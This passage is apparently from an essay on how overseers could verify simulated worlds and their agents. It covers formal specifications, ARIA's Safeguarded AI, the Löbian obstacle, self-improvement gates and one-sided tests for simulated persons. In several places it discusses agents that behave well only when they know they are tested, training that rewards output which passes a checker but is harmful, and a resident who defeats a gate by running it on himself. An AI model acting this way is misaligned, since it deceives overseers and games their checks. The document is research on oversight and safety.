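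Another reader raised a catastrophe that seemed almost impossible to specify: AI-generated persuasion that drives people effectively insane. A checker would apparently need a theory of good reasoning or of human values to recognise which arguments mislead people. davidad answered that the only argument people would accept from the AI would be a proof that its plan meets the specification. The plan would also score lower for making the world diverge from the course it would have taken without AI. The reader then asked how to define that divergence, since any useful plan changes the future in countless small ways. A definition loose enough to allow the useful changes might also allow the harmful persuasion.

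### A rule that misses its purpose

Some proposals for testing AI systems depend on controlling exactly what a simulated world contains. Cannell (2022), in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, suggests raising AI agents in a *simbox*, a sealed world with little technology, to find out whether they become altruistic. The agents would not have the concept of computation. An agent that knows it is being tested may behave well just to pass, and the test would then reveal little about how it behaves when it believes nobody is judging it. *A way to make solving alignment 10.000 times easier* turns the idea into rules for the world's contents. One rule bans computers, programming and any mention of AI, and three people would check every text for breaches.

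As a formal condition, the rule might read

∀x: not Computer(x), and not Mentions(x, computers), and not Mentions(x, programming), and not Mentions(x, AI).

Suppose the town's chapel contains a book which teaches that life is a trial, that an unseen judge watches everything people do, and that the kind will be rewarded after death. The book satisfies every clause. But residents who believe the book have the same motive to feign kindness as residents who have discovered the overseers, so the test no longer measures real kindness. Cannell considers judgemental religions a bigger difficulty than agents who realise that they live in a simulation.

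The obvious response is to add another clause. The second post also excludes real religious texts and offers its own scripture, in which an indifferent creator explains that he has made many separate worlds and looks in on this one every 500 years or so. The scripture never mentions a computer, but residents who read it would learn that other worlds exist and that somebody outside theirs occasionally watches. Another of the post's rules is meant to keep out this kind of information.

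Adding clauses does not help much with objects that are harmless on their own. A sluice gate, a float and a water channel would each pass, but people have built a small computer out of water, as the post notes. It proposes pausing the simulation if the amount of computation suddenly rises. Magic raises a similar problem. Cannell recommends it as a stand-in for technology, because a complicated system of magic would show how inventive the agents are. But if a spell can store a result, repeat a step and choose between two steps, the residents have a programming language.

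The rule can also exclude harmless things. A ledger recording the wages of the town's computer would fail, even though "computer" was once an ordinary job title for a person who did calculations.

The overseers wanted a world that gives residents no reason to think anyone is judging them. Stating this formally would require a model of a resident's mind, because the condition depends on what the resident would conclude from the objects around them. The ban on certain subjects is a proxy that is easier to check and usually close enough. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that proxies which track a goal well in ordinary circumstances can stop tracking it under optimisation, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. If a simulator writes books without regard to the rule, only a few will happen to avoid the banned subjects and still give residents reason to think they are being judged. If its developers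 train it to get as many books as possible past the checker, the training rewards these harmful books as much as harmless ones.

### Specifications written by machines

A longer specification can close more gaps, but it takes people longer to audit, and one as long as the town's inventory would save them no work. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could help by proposing specifications, criticising them, and searching for cases where two candidates disagree. For the sealed town, such a system might find a water mill that one draft of the rule accepts and another rejects, and the overseers would then have to think only about the mill.

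The main public attempt to build such tools is *Safeguarded AI*, a British programme that the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backs with £59 million. It began in 2024 and will run until the end of 2027. davidad led it for almost three years, then handed over to Nora Ammann in 2026 and became its technical adviser.

ARIA had intended to fund specialised AI systems that would carry out the guaranteed safe approach. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published in November 2025, davidad explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire many of the needed abilities anyway. ARIA cancelled that part of the programme and moved its £18 million into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann also concedes that governments are now less likely to agree in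 time on releasing powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers". The programme now aims to let large numbers of AI agents produce formal models, specifications and proofs, starting with cybersecurity.

Human judgement is still needed when machines write the proofs. Ammann observes that as AI systems take over the proofs, people must turn their attention to carefully understanding and auditing the specifications and the assumptions around them. The plan calls for tools that would help by bringing up edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, but it reports no experiment on how reliably people find the gaps in a machine-written specification.

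That experiment would matter more than faster proofs. In the 2025 interview, davidad notes that a proof is harder to cheat than a set of tests because it must cover every case, not only the tested ones. This helps when the specification is right. If the specification is wrong, the chapel's book could come with a valid proof that it mentions neither computers nor AI and still be unsuitable for the simulated world.

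### The case against formal verification

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that guarantees of this kind will not protect anyone from the most serious AI threats in the near future. A proof is about symbols, and its conclusions hold in the physical world only as far as the symbols describe it correctly. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that the landing software was free of certain internal faults, but the tool did not cover parachutes, dust or a defective transistor. Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

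Dickson then asks what it would take to prove that a new virus is harmless. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A simulation of the body would also need accurate starting data, but a map of one-millionth of a human brain took years to make and filled 1.4 petabytes. Misinformation looks even harder, because a chatbot's developer cannot know who will read a given answer, and so whose mind to model.

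One commenter objected that Dickson was attacking a stronger claim than the one being made. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. Checking that guarantee does not require simulating a human body.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies more generally that a model doesn't need to be exact to support a guarantee. A model that specifies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the temperature, and a proof that relies on the limit will hold. Ammann calls such a model a *sound overapproximation* because it allows for everything that might happen, and perhaps for much that won't. The guarantee can also be modest, for instance that the chance of overheating is at most 1 per cent. While the system runs, a monitor can compare events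 with the model and hand control to a simpler backup if they diverge. Ammann adds that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that in this one they are at least written down.

This answers Dickson's demand for exact physics and complete data, but it works much better for temperatures than for people. One critic, commenting on Ammann's post, asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. A model in which readers may respond to a letter in any way is sound but useless. It allows for a reader who responds to a bakery's price list by robbing a bank, so a checker would have to reject every letter in the town. With any narrower model, the checker could approve more letters, but the model might be false, and nobody has shown how to prove that it isn't.

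The two sides are closest on software. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds is sceptical of most of these proposals but welcomes using AI to write verified programs, though not as a replacement for other work on AI safety. There is good evidence that verified software resists attack. Ammann cites HACMS, a project of the American defence research agency DARPA, in which verified components withstood sustained attempts to break into real systems, including a helicopter with people aboard. So far, the effort needed to verify software has grown steeply with the size of the system, and ARIA is betting that AI will change this. Proofs about software also assume that the hardware works as described, and attackers have defeated some verified systems by exploiting physical properties of their chips, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge.

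For the town, then, the critics' case barely applies to the condition that no houses overlap, because the code that runs the town determines what is in it. The case has some force against the claim that no resident can reach the internet, because that claim concerns software running on real machines. It is strongest against the claim that no resident can manipulate the people who read the town's letters.

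Overseers can avoid part of that last problem by specifying the channel instead of the reader. For risky agents, Cannell would let at most a few bits out of the simbox, such as a score. A limit on the number of bits is easy to write formally, and a resident who can send only a pass or a fail can do very little to persuade the overseers. But the overseers then learn almost nothing else about the town. The limit also doesn't help a resident who can suffer, and there is no agreed definition of suffering to put into a specification.

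## Can a simulator prove in advance that the agents it simulates are acceptable?

A simulator that must supply a proof with every resident could try to derive it from the resident's design. Before creating a postman, for example, the simulator would examine his program and prove that whatever he does will be acceptable. Marks argues that no simulator can do this, because of an older result about agents that build other agents.

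### Why simulating an agent resembles building one

A robot's program determines its decisions. A simulator that runs the same program on the same inputs gets the same decisions, and if a simulated post office has a working email connection, the robot's emails reach the same people. This supports Marks's view that simulating an agent amounts to creating one. In *the loebian obstacle and why you should care*, a 2023 post, Marks infers that what holds for creating dangerous agents should also hold for simulating them. A theory of which agents a builder can safely create would then also cover which agents a simulator can safely run.

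*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) began such a theory. A *tiling agent* approves the construction of successors very similar to itself, including in their goals. The successors approve similar successors in turn, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. In the town, the simulator might create a postmaster who runs his own simulation with another postmaster in it. If any agent in this chain drops the goal, everything after that agent is unreliable.

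A builder that could foresee its successor's every action could check them all beforehand, but it would have little use for a successor. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) takes from the 2013 paper what it calls the Vingean principle: a theory of tiling has to allow for builders that cannot predict what their successors will do. A chess programmer usually can't predict the program's next move, but can still have good reasons to expect a strong one. Similarly, the builder has to reason about how the successor makes decisions.

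### The argument, step by step

Let the simulator be the builder and a postman its successor. The goal, G, is that nobody outside the town comes to harm. To make the simulator's task as easy as possible, suppose that it knows its surroundings completely and that nothing there happens by chance. It designs the postman to act only after proving, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action serves the goal. For any action b, let "b → G" mean "if the postman does b, the goal is met". The simulator then reasons as follows.

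1. The postman's program shows that, for every action b, he does b only if his axioms prove "b → G".
2. For every action b, if his axioms prove "b → G", then "b → G" is true.
3. Therefore, whatever the postman does, the goal is met.

The simulator can establish the first line by reading the program. It must also prove the second line, which states that the postman's proofs are reliable, but it generally can't, even though the postman uses the same axioms as the simulator.

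The reason is a theorem that the mathematician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □φ for "the system proves φ", where the system is any standard set of axioms that includes basic arithmetic. The second line then consists of statements of the form □φ → φ. Löb's theorem is that

if the system proves □φ → φ, then it proves φ.

So the simulator cannot prove that the postman's proof of "b → G" would be reliable unless its own axioms already prove "b → G" without mentioning the postman. To approve him in advance, it would need such a proof for every action he might take, including actions that neither of them has thought of. No consistent system can prove □φ → φ for every statement φ, because if it proved this for "0 = 1", then by Löb's theorem it would also prove that 0 = 1.

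The proof of the theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let ψ be the sentence "if the system proves this sentence, then φ", so that ψ is equivalent to □ψ → φ. Suppose the system proves ψ. Then it proves □ψ → φ. It also proves □ψ, because checking a proof is a mechanical task that the system can describe. From these two it proves φ. The system can carry out this whole piece of reasoning itself, so it proves

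□ψ → □φ.

Assume that the system also proves □φ → φ. Combining the two, it proves □ψ → φ. This is equivalent to ψ, so the system proves ψ. It therefore also proves □ψ, and from □ψ and □ψ → φ it proves φ.

This difficulty in approving successors is called the *Löbian obstacle*. It arises even if the postman has no flaws, because he uses the axioms the simulator relies on for all its own work, and the simulator cannot prove that those axioms are reliable. Giving him stronger axioms would make matters worse, because a proof that the stronger axioms are reliable would also show that the simulator's own axioms are.

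### How Marks applies it to simulators

Marks restates the argument in terms of *Cartesian objects*, which extend the Cartesian frames of the previous section. A frame is a table with a row for each action, a column for each state of the environment and an outcome in each cell. A Cartesian object adds a dimension for each further agent. If the simulator, the postman and the rest of the town each have three options, the table becomes a cube of 27 possible worlds.

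Creating the postman turns the simulator's flat table into this cube. In Marks's version, the simulator creates him only if it can ensure that he never acts without a proof that his action serves the goal. "Ensure" means that the simulator has an option that brings this about no matter what everyone else does. But this establishes only the first line of the argument and leaves the second missing, so the Cartesian objects help describe the situation but don't change the obstacle.

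Marks also defines two standards a simulator might aim for. Let S be a set of worlds with some desired property. S is *inevitable* if every world that the agents' choices can lead to is in S. S is *viable* if every world whose probability exceeds a threshold θ is in S. A proof would have to cover every case, which the obstacle rules out, so Marks turns to informal, partial guarantees as a next-best alternative. Marks proposes to obtain them from partial simulations, which a later section examines.

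A probability threshold is sensible, because overseers may do better to act today on a 99 per cent chance of success than to wait a year for certainty. But Marks's definition, read literally, applies the threshold to each world separately. Suppose the town can turn out in 1,000 equally likely ways and θ is 1 per cent. Each world has a probability of 0.1 per cent, so none exceeds the threshold, and the condition is satisfied even if a resident defrauds somebody in all 1,000. The overseers need a limit on the total probability of the worlds outside S. They also need a way to calculate that probability before the town runs, which the definition does not provide.

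The argument comes from a single-author preprint. The abstract says that a proof by inspection of design is impossible, but the main text says only that it "might be impossible".

### Is a simulator really a builder?

The claim that running an agent has the same effects as building one is sound, but the 2013 theory also depends on other assumptions that many simulators don't meet.

The argument from Löb's theorem assumes that both builder and successor decide by formal proof. A language model has no fixed axioms, and the characters it plays do not look for a proof before they act. The argument's first step fails for such a simulator, because nobody can show from the model's design how a given character will make decisions. Löb's theorem becomes relevant only once somebody can show this.

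The theory also requires successors to share the builder's goal, but most objects in the town don't have to share it to be acceptable. Marks aims for simulated optimizers that all rank outcomes the way a chosen person would. But a resident who wants to rob the town's bank may be acceptable if he can't affect anyone outside and nobody inside can suffer. The previous section's check for network instructions doesn't rely on anything a resident might prove or believe, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to it.

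Finally, a builder may lose control of its successor once the successor starts work. A simulator runs every step of the postman's program itself, so it can examine an email before releasing it. The simulator is therefore in a considerably better position than the builder, if the overseers are willing to approve actions one at a time.

### What a simulator can still prove

Suppose the postman gives the simulator a complete proof that sending a certain letter serves the goal. If the simulator checks that every line follows from axioms it shares, it has proved the conclusion itself and doesn't need a general principle that the postman is reliable. Löb's theorem blocks the step from "a proof exists" to "the conclusion is true" only when nobody has produced the proof.

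The obstacle therefore concerns blanket approval in advance. The simulator can still check proofs one at a time. This works for an email, which the simulator can delay until the check is complete, but not for suffering that occurs while the postman is still thinking, because the simulator is already running him by then.

Blanket approval is possible too if the simulator has stronger axioms than the residents. Call the residents' system T₀. Form a stronger system, T₁, by adding to T₀ every statement of the form

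if T₀ proves φ, then φ.

A simulator that reasons in T₁ has the second line of the argument as an axiom, so it can approve, before they run, all residents who act only on proofs in T₀. This case, which Marks's preprint omits, considerably weakens the claim of impossibility. A simulator still cannot approve residents whose axioms are as strong as its own.

A simulator has to be larger than anything it simulates, but that does not guarantee this condition, because a program's size does not determine the strength of its axioms. A short program can list all the proofs of a very strong system, so a simple resident could rely on axioms that the simulator cannot prove reliable. The overseers would therefore have to specify the residents' axioms. They would also have to accept T₁, and no proof in T₁ can establish that T₁ is reliable. People have to make that judgement, but only once rather than for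 each resident.

Limits on computing power don't easily solve the problem either. Suppose the postman considers only proofs of at most 1,000 symbols. In principle, the simulator could then check every sequence up to that length and either find a proof of "b → G" or establish that the postman will never find one. But with 50 symbols there are about 10^1,699 such sequences. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited memory and speed in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). It is still unclear how strongly the theorem constrains such reasoners. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists a related open problem: if a system has a k-symbol proof of □φ → φ, how long might the shortest proof of φ be?

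### Chains, outside beliefs and promised proofs

A simulator can approve residents who reason in a weaker logical system than its own, but those residents may want to run simulations too. If the simulator uses a system T₃, it can approve residents who use T₂. Those residents can approve agents in their own simulations who use T₁, and the T₁ agents can approve agents who use T₀. The T₀ agents cannot approve anyone in this way. Each generation is logically weaker than the one before it, so a finite chain of systems supports only a finite number of levels.

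This is a serious drawback for an AI that is meant to improve itself indefinitely, but it may be tolerable for a town, whose overseers may be content with two or three levels of nested towns. One alternative Marks raised in 2023 was to limit the depth of such hierarchies, if that is possible. The chain of systems would enforce a limit only if every simulator refused to create agents it could not approve.

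Another proposal is to let the agent believe that its logic is sound without deriving that belief from the logic. According to *escaping the loebian obstacle*, such an agent would accept a proof from any source for the same reason it accepts its own, and could delegate proofs to subordinates. A reply to the post objects that the agent plus its extra belief amounts to a new system, which endorses the old one but not itself. If so, the proposal is the first link of the chain again, and would cover residents who use the old logic but not those who also hold the extra belief.

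In *Working through a small tiling result*, a post from May 2025, the builder proves that a proof of its successor's safety will exist, rather than proving directly that the successor is safe. In symbols, the builder proves □φ, so it never needs the forbidden step from □φ to φ. A person who considers the axioms sound can take that step from outside. The post describes the method as probably brittle, and the method still relies on human confidence in the axioms.

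### Replacing proof with probability

Löb's theorem is about proof, but most real decisions rest on something weaker. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that the theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. A simulator can be 99.9 per cent confident in the postman's conclusions without claiming to have proved them.

Probabilities that refer to themselves also cause problems. For example, no exact probability fits the sentence "this system assigns me a probability below one half". In 2013, Christiano and three co-authors proposed a remedy called *probabilistic reflection*, in which a system's beliefs about its own probabilities can be arbitrarily accurate but never quite exact. The loss of precision is negligible. The main drawback, as Demski and colleagues note, is that no actual computer could carry out the method.

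In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues introduced *logical induction*, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anybody has proved or refuted them, and revises those probabilities as it computes for longer. A computer can run it, at least in principle. Its standard of rationality is that no simple, quickly computable betting strategy can exploit it. One reader of *the loebian obstacle and why you should care* thought that reasoning about systems more complex than oneself should look more like logical induction than like formal proof.

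The procedure's early probabilities can be almost anything, because it has not yet had time to make them coherent. Overseers who need a verdict before a resident runs would have to know how much computing is enough, but the guarantee applies only in the long run.

*Understanding Trust* instead considers agents that maximise expected utility. An agent trusts its later self if it wouldn't prefer to modify that self, given the chance. Suppose the postman can reprogram himself at noon to post a particular letter in the evening. If he expects his evening self to pick the best available action by the standard he uses at noon, he gains nothing by reprogramming himself.

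Demski and colleagues present a theorem that, under five assumptions, an agent using *updateless decision theory* never strictly prefers to modify itself. Such an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation. Two of the assumptions are especially strong. The first is that each modification can change only one later choice. The second is that the agent already estimates the value of its best later choice as accurately as if it knew what that choice would be. They compare the second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They describe their results as preliminary sketches.

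A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, claims to relax the second of these assumptions. If the estimate is too low by ε, the apparent gain from self-modification is at most ε, and the average error tends to zero as the agent learns. However, the number of errors can grow without limit even as the average tends to zero. For example, a postman who makes a serious error on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on will have made 100 errors in 10,000 days and 1,000 errors in 1,000,000 days, although his error rate will have fallen from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

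Even a perfect theorem of this kind would show only that an agent keeps its goals, not that the goals are good. A postman whose goal is fraud could satisfy all five assumptions and would then not want to become honest. In the November 2024 post *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski reports a limited tiling result for agents based on logical induction, but adds that researchers might solve this whole area without learning much about when people can trust AI systems.

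### Gates that an agent can anticipate

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) find a related limit for AI systems that rewrite themselves. They study an automatic gate that must accept or reject each proposed new version of a program. They require it to always give an answer, never accept a version that is not an improvement, and never reject one that is.

No such gate exists. For any proposed gate, the proof constructs a program that the gate misjudges. In the town, this would be a resident whose program contains a copy of the gate. He runs the gate on himself, then commits fraud if it accepts him and behaves honestly if it rejects him, so the gate is wrong either way. The researchers point out that this result for a single gate is close to Rice's theorem. They also show that two easier tasks are impossible in general, namely finding just one improvement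 among a list of proposals, and judging programs with a gate that makes random choices and may err up to a third of the time on each program.

Stronger axioms get a simulator past the Löbian obstacle, but the fraudster defeats any gate that always answers, however strong its axioms are. The guarantees are possible again if the gate handles a limited number of proposals and evaluates each by its behaviour over a limited number of steps, because it can then run them all. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly requires only approximate trust in a successor over a bounded period.

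Running every candidate does not help overseers who must judge residents before those residents run. Bounded tests can also mislead overseers over time. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which each version scores higher than the last on the bounded test but lower on the quality the test was meant to measure. A gate that approved every version that outscored the previous one would accept the entire series.

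## Can a test be built to err only towards rejection?

The fraudster who runs a copy of the gate on himself defeats any gate that must never make a mistake, but not one that may reject good objects. When a gate of the second kind rejects him, he behaves honestly, so the rejection is a mistake, but nobody loses any money. A *one-sided test* may reject good objects but is designed never to accept a bad one. The sound checkers that may return "unknown" are an example.

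### Nonperson predicates

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the clearest example of a test that errs only towards rejection. A *nonperson predicate* takes a program and returns either "definitely not a person" or "don't know". It may return "don't know" for a pocket calculator, but it must never return "definitely not a person" for a program that is a person, meaning a conscious being with moral rights.

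Yudkowsky wanted such a test because an AI might create people in the course of predicting them. Astronomers discovered Neptune because a model that tracked the planets moment by moment let them see that Uranus was straying from its expected path. An AI surrounded by people would also look for detailed models, and the most accurate model of a woman would reproduce whatever makes her say that she is conscious. That model may be a person too, though not necessarily the same person. The AI would try many models and discard most of them when they didn't fit the evidence, so it might create trillions of people who die when their models are discarded.

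According to Yudkowsky, nobody knows whether a model covering a range of possible people, rather than one exact person, would be conscious, though it would be convenient if it were not. *Mindcrime*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, adds that an AI might create conscious beings by imagining alien civilisations or possible new versions of itself.

The town's overseers face the problem more directly, because they want the simulator to produce residents. They also need a stricter test than Yudkowsky's, because a simulated dog might suffer without being a person. An object is safe in this respect only if it can't suffer.

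### Combining several tests

Adding a check usually makes it harder for an object to get in, because the object has to pass every check. One-sided tests combine the other way: an object can enter if any one of them clears it. Let G be the set of good objects, and let A₁, A₂ and A₃ be the sets that three tests accept. If each of these sets lies inside G, then so does

A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ A₃,

the set of objects that at least one test accepts. A further sound test can therefore let in more good objects without letting in any bad ones.

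This allows the overseers to start with the cheapest test and use the others only on what remains. Yudkowsky hoped that a quick test would clear the vast majority of an AI's models, so that the AI would need more specific tests only when it modelled actual people. The town also consists mostly of things like doors and road signs. With invented figures, the process might go as follows:

| Test | Time per object | Objects tested | Objects cleared | Objects left over |
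|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on size | 1 millisecond | 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| List of approved kinds | 1 second | 100,000 | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Detailed analysis of the program | 10 minutes | 20,000 | 12,000 | 8,000 |

On one computer this takes about 140 days, almost all of it spent on the detailed analysis. Running the detailed analysis on the whole town would take 19 years. The three tests together clear 99.2 per cent of the town.

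Real tests may not be perfectly one-sided. Suppose that test i wrongly clears a randomly chosen object with probability eᵢ. The probability that at least one test wrongly clears it is then at most

e₁ + e₂ + e₃.

This holds even if the tests aren't independent, because overlap between their mistakes lowers the total. If the three probabilities are 1, 10 and 50 in a million, the overseers should expect at most 61 wrongly cleared objects in the town. Skipping the detailed analysis would reduce that to 11 but leave 20,000 objects undecided instead of 8,000.

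The overseers can't confirm such low error rates by sampling. Under the 3/n rule, they would have to review three million objects without finding a mistake to bound the rate at one in a million, and they would have to recognise a person whenever they saw one. They have to rely instead on an argument that certain programs cannot be persons. Yudkowsky admitted that he had only trivial tests of this kind.

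### Limits on size

One possible argument for approving a simulation is that it is too simple to contain a harmful program. Marks wrote in 2023 that a very simple simulation is unlikely to contain a program as advanced as a general intelligence. But nobody knows the simplest program that could do harm from inside a simulation, so nobody can set the complexity limit for approval. Marks offered the limit as an illustration rather than something worth calculating, and expected it to matter less as simulators became more powerful.

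Marks measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that generates it. No procedure can calculate this length for every object, but a one-sided test needs only an upper limit, and the length of the object's actual program provides one. If 500 bits of code generate a street lamp, its complexity is at most 500 bits.

A short program isn't always harmless. A few lines of code can list every possible program and run them all, a little at a time. Given enough time and memory, that code would run every person that any program can produce. *Computation Hazards*, a post that summarises early discussions of the problem, makes this point about Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction that tries all possible programs. One commenter thought such methods could never run for long enough to matter, but agreed that any accidental danger would probably come from small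 programs that run for a very long time.

The overseers therefore have to limit memory or running time as well. If an object has n bits of memory and receives nothing from outside, it has at most 2^n possible states, so after 2^n steps it must have stopped or begun to repeat. A lamp with 10 bits of memory, for example, has at most 1,024 states. *Computation Hazards* says that a program which repeats itself after a short period is unlikely to be a person. A limit of 10 bits would clear most lamps and doors, while any interesting resident would need far more memory. Nobody knows where the limit should be between those two levels.

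A limit on calculation does little for worlds that a language model simulates. The model does about the same amount of calculation for each word fragment whether the scene contains a rock or a grieving widow, so the limit would approve both or neither.

### Lists of approved kinds

A *whitelist* names the kinds of object that may enter and excludes everything else. If the overseers forget to include something in a whitelist, they lose only a good object, whereas an omission from a list of banned objects may let a bad one in. A whitelist can also name permitted changes instead of objects. For example, a household robot might be free to turn dirty plates into clean ones but lose reward for any change not on its list. The robot then has a reason not to break a vase, even if nobody thought to mention vases.

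The kinds on the list must be narrow. Arbital's article warns against permanently approving any class of programs that is *Turing-complete*, meaning able to carry out any computation. Even gravity models like those used for the solar system could be unsafe, because an enormous system of orbiting bodies could form a computer that runs a person. *Computation Hazards* raises the same worry about some board games. A commenter replied that computers built on an ordinary chess or Go board would be trivial, since the proofs of Turing-completeness need boards of unlimited size. An entry that reads "up to 20 planets, for up to 1,000 steps" is therefore much safer than one that reads "planets".

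A list of kinds can also miss what an object contains. A list that includes letters covers a letter containing a bank's password as well as a birthday greeting. One that includes changes to a ledger covers forgeries as well as corrections, because both leave the object a ledger. Objects that are each on the list can also combine into something that isn't, as the sluice gates did when they formed a computer.

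### Staying close to approved examples

Overseers who can't list the permitted kinds may still be able to give examples. A *conservative concept* accepts a new object only if it closely resembles approved ones. Taylor and colleagues (2016) imagine showing an AI 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then asking it to make a screwdriver. The simplest rule that separates the two groups may also accept a tiny screwdriver that is cheap to make but useless. The narrowest rule accepts only exact copies of the 10,000 examples, so the AI can't make anything. They want a rule between these extremes that leads the AI to make a fairly ordinary screwdriver.

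Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* illustrates the choice with numbers. Suppose a person approves 3, 5, 13 and 19 and rejects 4, 14 and 28. The rule "odd numbers" fits these verdicts, but it also accepts −1 and 9^999. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" is more conservative, and "prime numbers from 3 to 19" is more conservative still. The rule "only 3, 5, 13 and 19" accepts nothing new.

An advantage of this method is that the overseers don't have to foresee every fault. The article's example is an AI that makes burritos. If the AI accepts any burrito that differs from the rejected examples, someone has to show it a burrito containing each possible poison as a rejected example. If it instead stays close to the approved burritos, none of which was poisonous, it may avoid poisons that nobody mentioned.

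One way to build such a concept is to keep several rules and accept an object only when all of them do. Taylor and colleagues discuss a method called KWIK, short for "knows what it knows", which keeps every rule that is still plausible and gives a verdict only if they agree. With "odd numbers" and "prime numbers" as the plausible rules, it would accept 7 and reject 8. It would call 9 ambiguous and ask a person. In suitable conditions it makes no serious errors and asks only a limited number of questions. But one of its rules has to be correct, and efficient versions exist only for simple sets of rules. (The next section considers what ordinary learned classifiers can do.)

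Resemblance also depends on what the designers compare. Two post offices may look identical from the street even if the clerk in one follows a short script and the clerk in the other has a detailed simulated mind. Arbital's article therefore recommends comparing the things themselves rather than pictures of them. Even that may not be enough, because one added line can make a program start another program that contains a person. Taylor and colleagues say it is not yet clear what would count as a reasonable conservative concept.

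### What remains undecided

Even if a test clears 99.2 per cent of the town, the remaining 8,000 objects may be the reason for building the town. If the overseers want to study how residents behave in a crisis, 992,000 doors, lamps and signs cannot replace the residents. Arbital's *Nonperson predicate* gives the extreme case, a test that approves rocks and answers "don't know" about everything else. That test would be perfectly safe, but nobody could build a useful AI from what it approves.

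The undecided objects would also exceed the overseers' budget of 3,000 reviews. Sending them to people might not help anyway, because people don't know which programs are conscious either.

The overseers could instead ask for simpler residents. Arbital's *Mindcrime* suggests limiting an AI to a narrow class of models that its designers are fairly sure are not sentient. A simulated baker who chooses among 500 prewritten replies would probably qualify. Residents this simple would be adequate for an exercise in ordering bread but not for a study of grief, where they would be less realistic in the respects the researchers want to study.

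Optimisation can also undermine a one-sided test, as it could the rule about the town's books. If the simulator looks for the best model of a person among the programs the test clears, it is especially likely to choose one of the few persons the test missed, perhaps an ordinary mind in disguised code. A test that very rarely errs on randomly chosen programs may therefore err often on the ones the simulator proposes.

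### Tests that create what they look for

If the overseers test a resident by asking whether she is conscious, the simulator has already run her by the time she answers. Bogdan Butnaru points out that a less obvious version of this problem affects any complicated test. To analyse a program, a test may run parts of it or build a model for comparison, and that could itself create a person, even if the original program would not. Checking the test with a second test raises the same question about the second one.

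The regress ends when the overseers reach a test so simple that they can see it isn't a person, such as a program that counts the bits in another program's memory. The overseers can then require the more complicated tests to stay within limits that the simple test has approved. This excludes some of the most informative analyses, but it gives the process a safe starting point.

Asking a capable AI to decide what counts as a person runs into the same difficulty. Arbital's *Mindcrime* argues that an AI might answer by simulating people as they think about consciousness, so asking would be safe only if somebody had already answered the question. One commenter on the article found this implausible, arguing that an AI with only a rough understanding of people's views would know that they object to detailed simulations of people, and could ask about doubtful cases or avoid them. Yudkowsky replied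 that an AI could read much of what he had written about consciousness and still not know how to apply it to computer programs.

The objection is persuasive for obvious cases, such as an exact copy of somebody's mind, which a general description of what people care about is probably enough to exclude. It is less persuasive for a one-sided test, which has to be right about unusual cases too. Setting all doubtful cases aside would make the test safe again, but it would leave more residents neither approved nor rejected.

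### Indicators of consciousness

To rule out that an object is a person, a test must show that the object lacks some feature that every person has. Yudkowsky observed that this requires only half of a theory of consciousness, since nobody has to say which features are sufficient. But he doubted that people could clear up half of their confusion about consciousness without clearing up the rest.

The best-known list of candidate features comes from Butlin, Long and colleagues. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) reports that in 2023 they derived 14 indicators of consciousness from five groups of scientific theories. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) includes among these whether the system shares information between its modules in a globally coordinated way and whether it maintains a model of its own attention. The group concluded that no AI system of the time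 was conscious, but they saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that had the indicators. In 2024 Campero compiled indicators specifically for pleasant and unpleasant experiences, which is closer to what the town's overseers need.

The overseers could turn such a list into a one-sided test by clearing only objects that have none of the indicators. Because the indicators concern how a system processes information, the overseers could look for some of them in a resident's code without running it. The test would reject a simple program that happened to have an indicator, but a one-sided test allows mistaken rejections.

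According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025), each indicator on the list shifts the probability that a system is conscious but doesn't settle the matter, so a system that lacks them all could still be conscious. Suppose the overseers start with a 10 per cent probability that residents of a certain design are conscious, or odds of 1 to 9, and think a conscious design is one-twentieth as likely as an unconscious one to lack every indicator. If the design lacks them all, the odds fall to 1 to 180, or a probability of about 0.55 per cent.

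The true probability could be higher if the list leaves out something important. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) argues that indicators don't establish whether there is a subject to have the experiences, and treats some systems with few indicators as possible "alien" subjects. It adds that consciousness might require a physical property that no list of software features includes. *From cacophony to hierarchy* extends the indicator method to theories that tie consciousness to physical causes, living organisms or particular materials, but even a longer list covers only theories that somebody has proposed.

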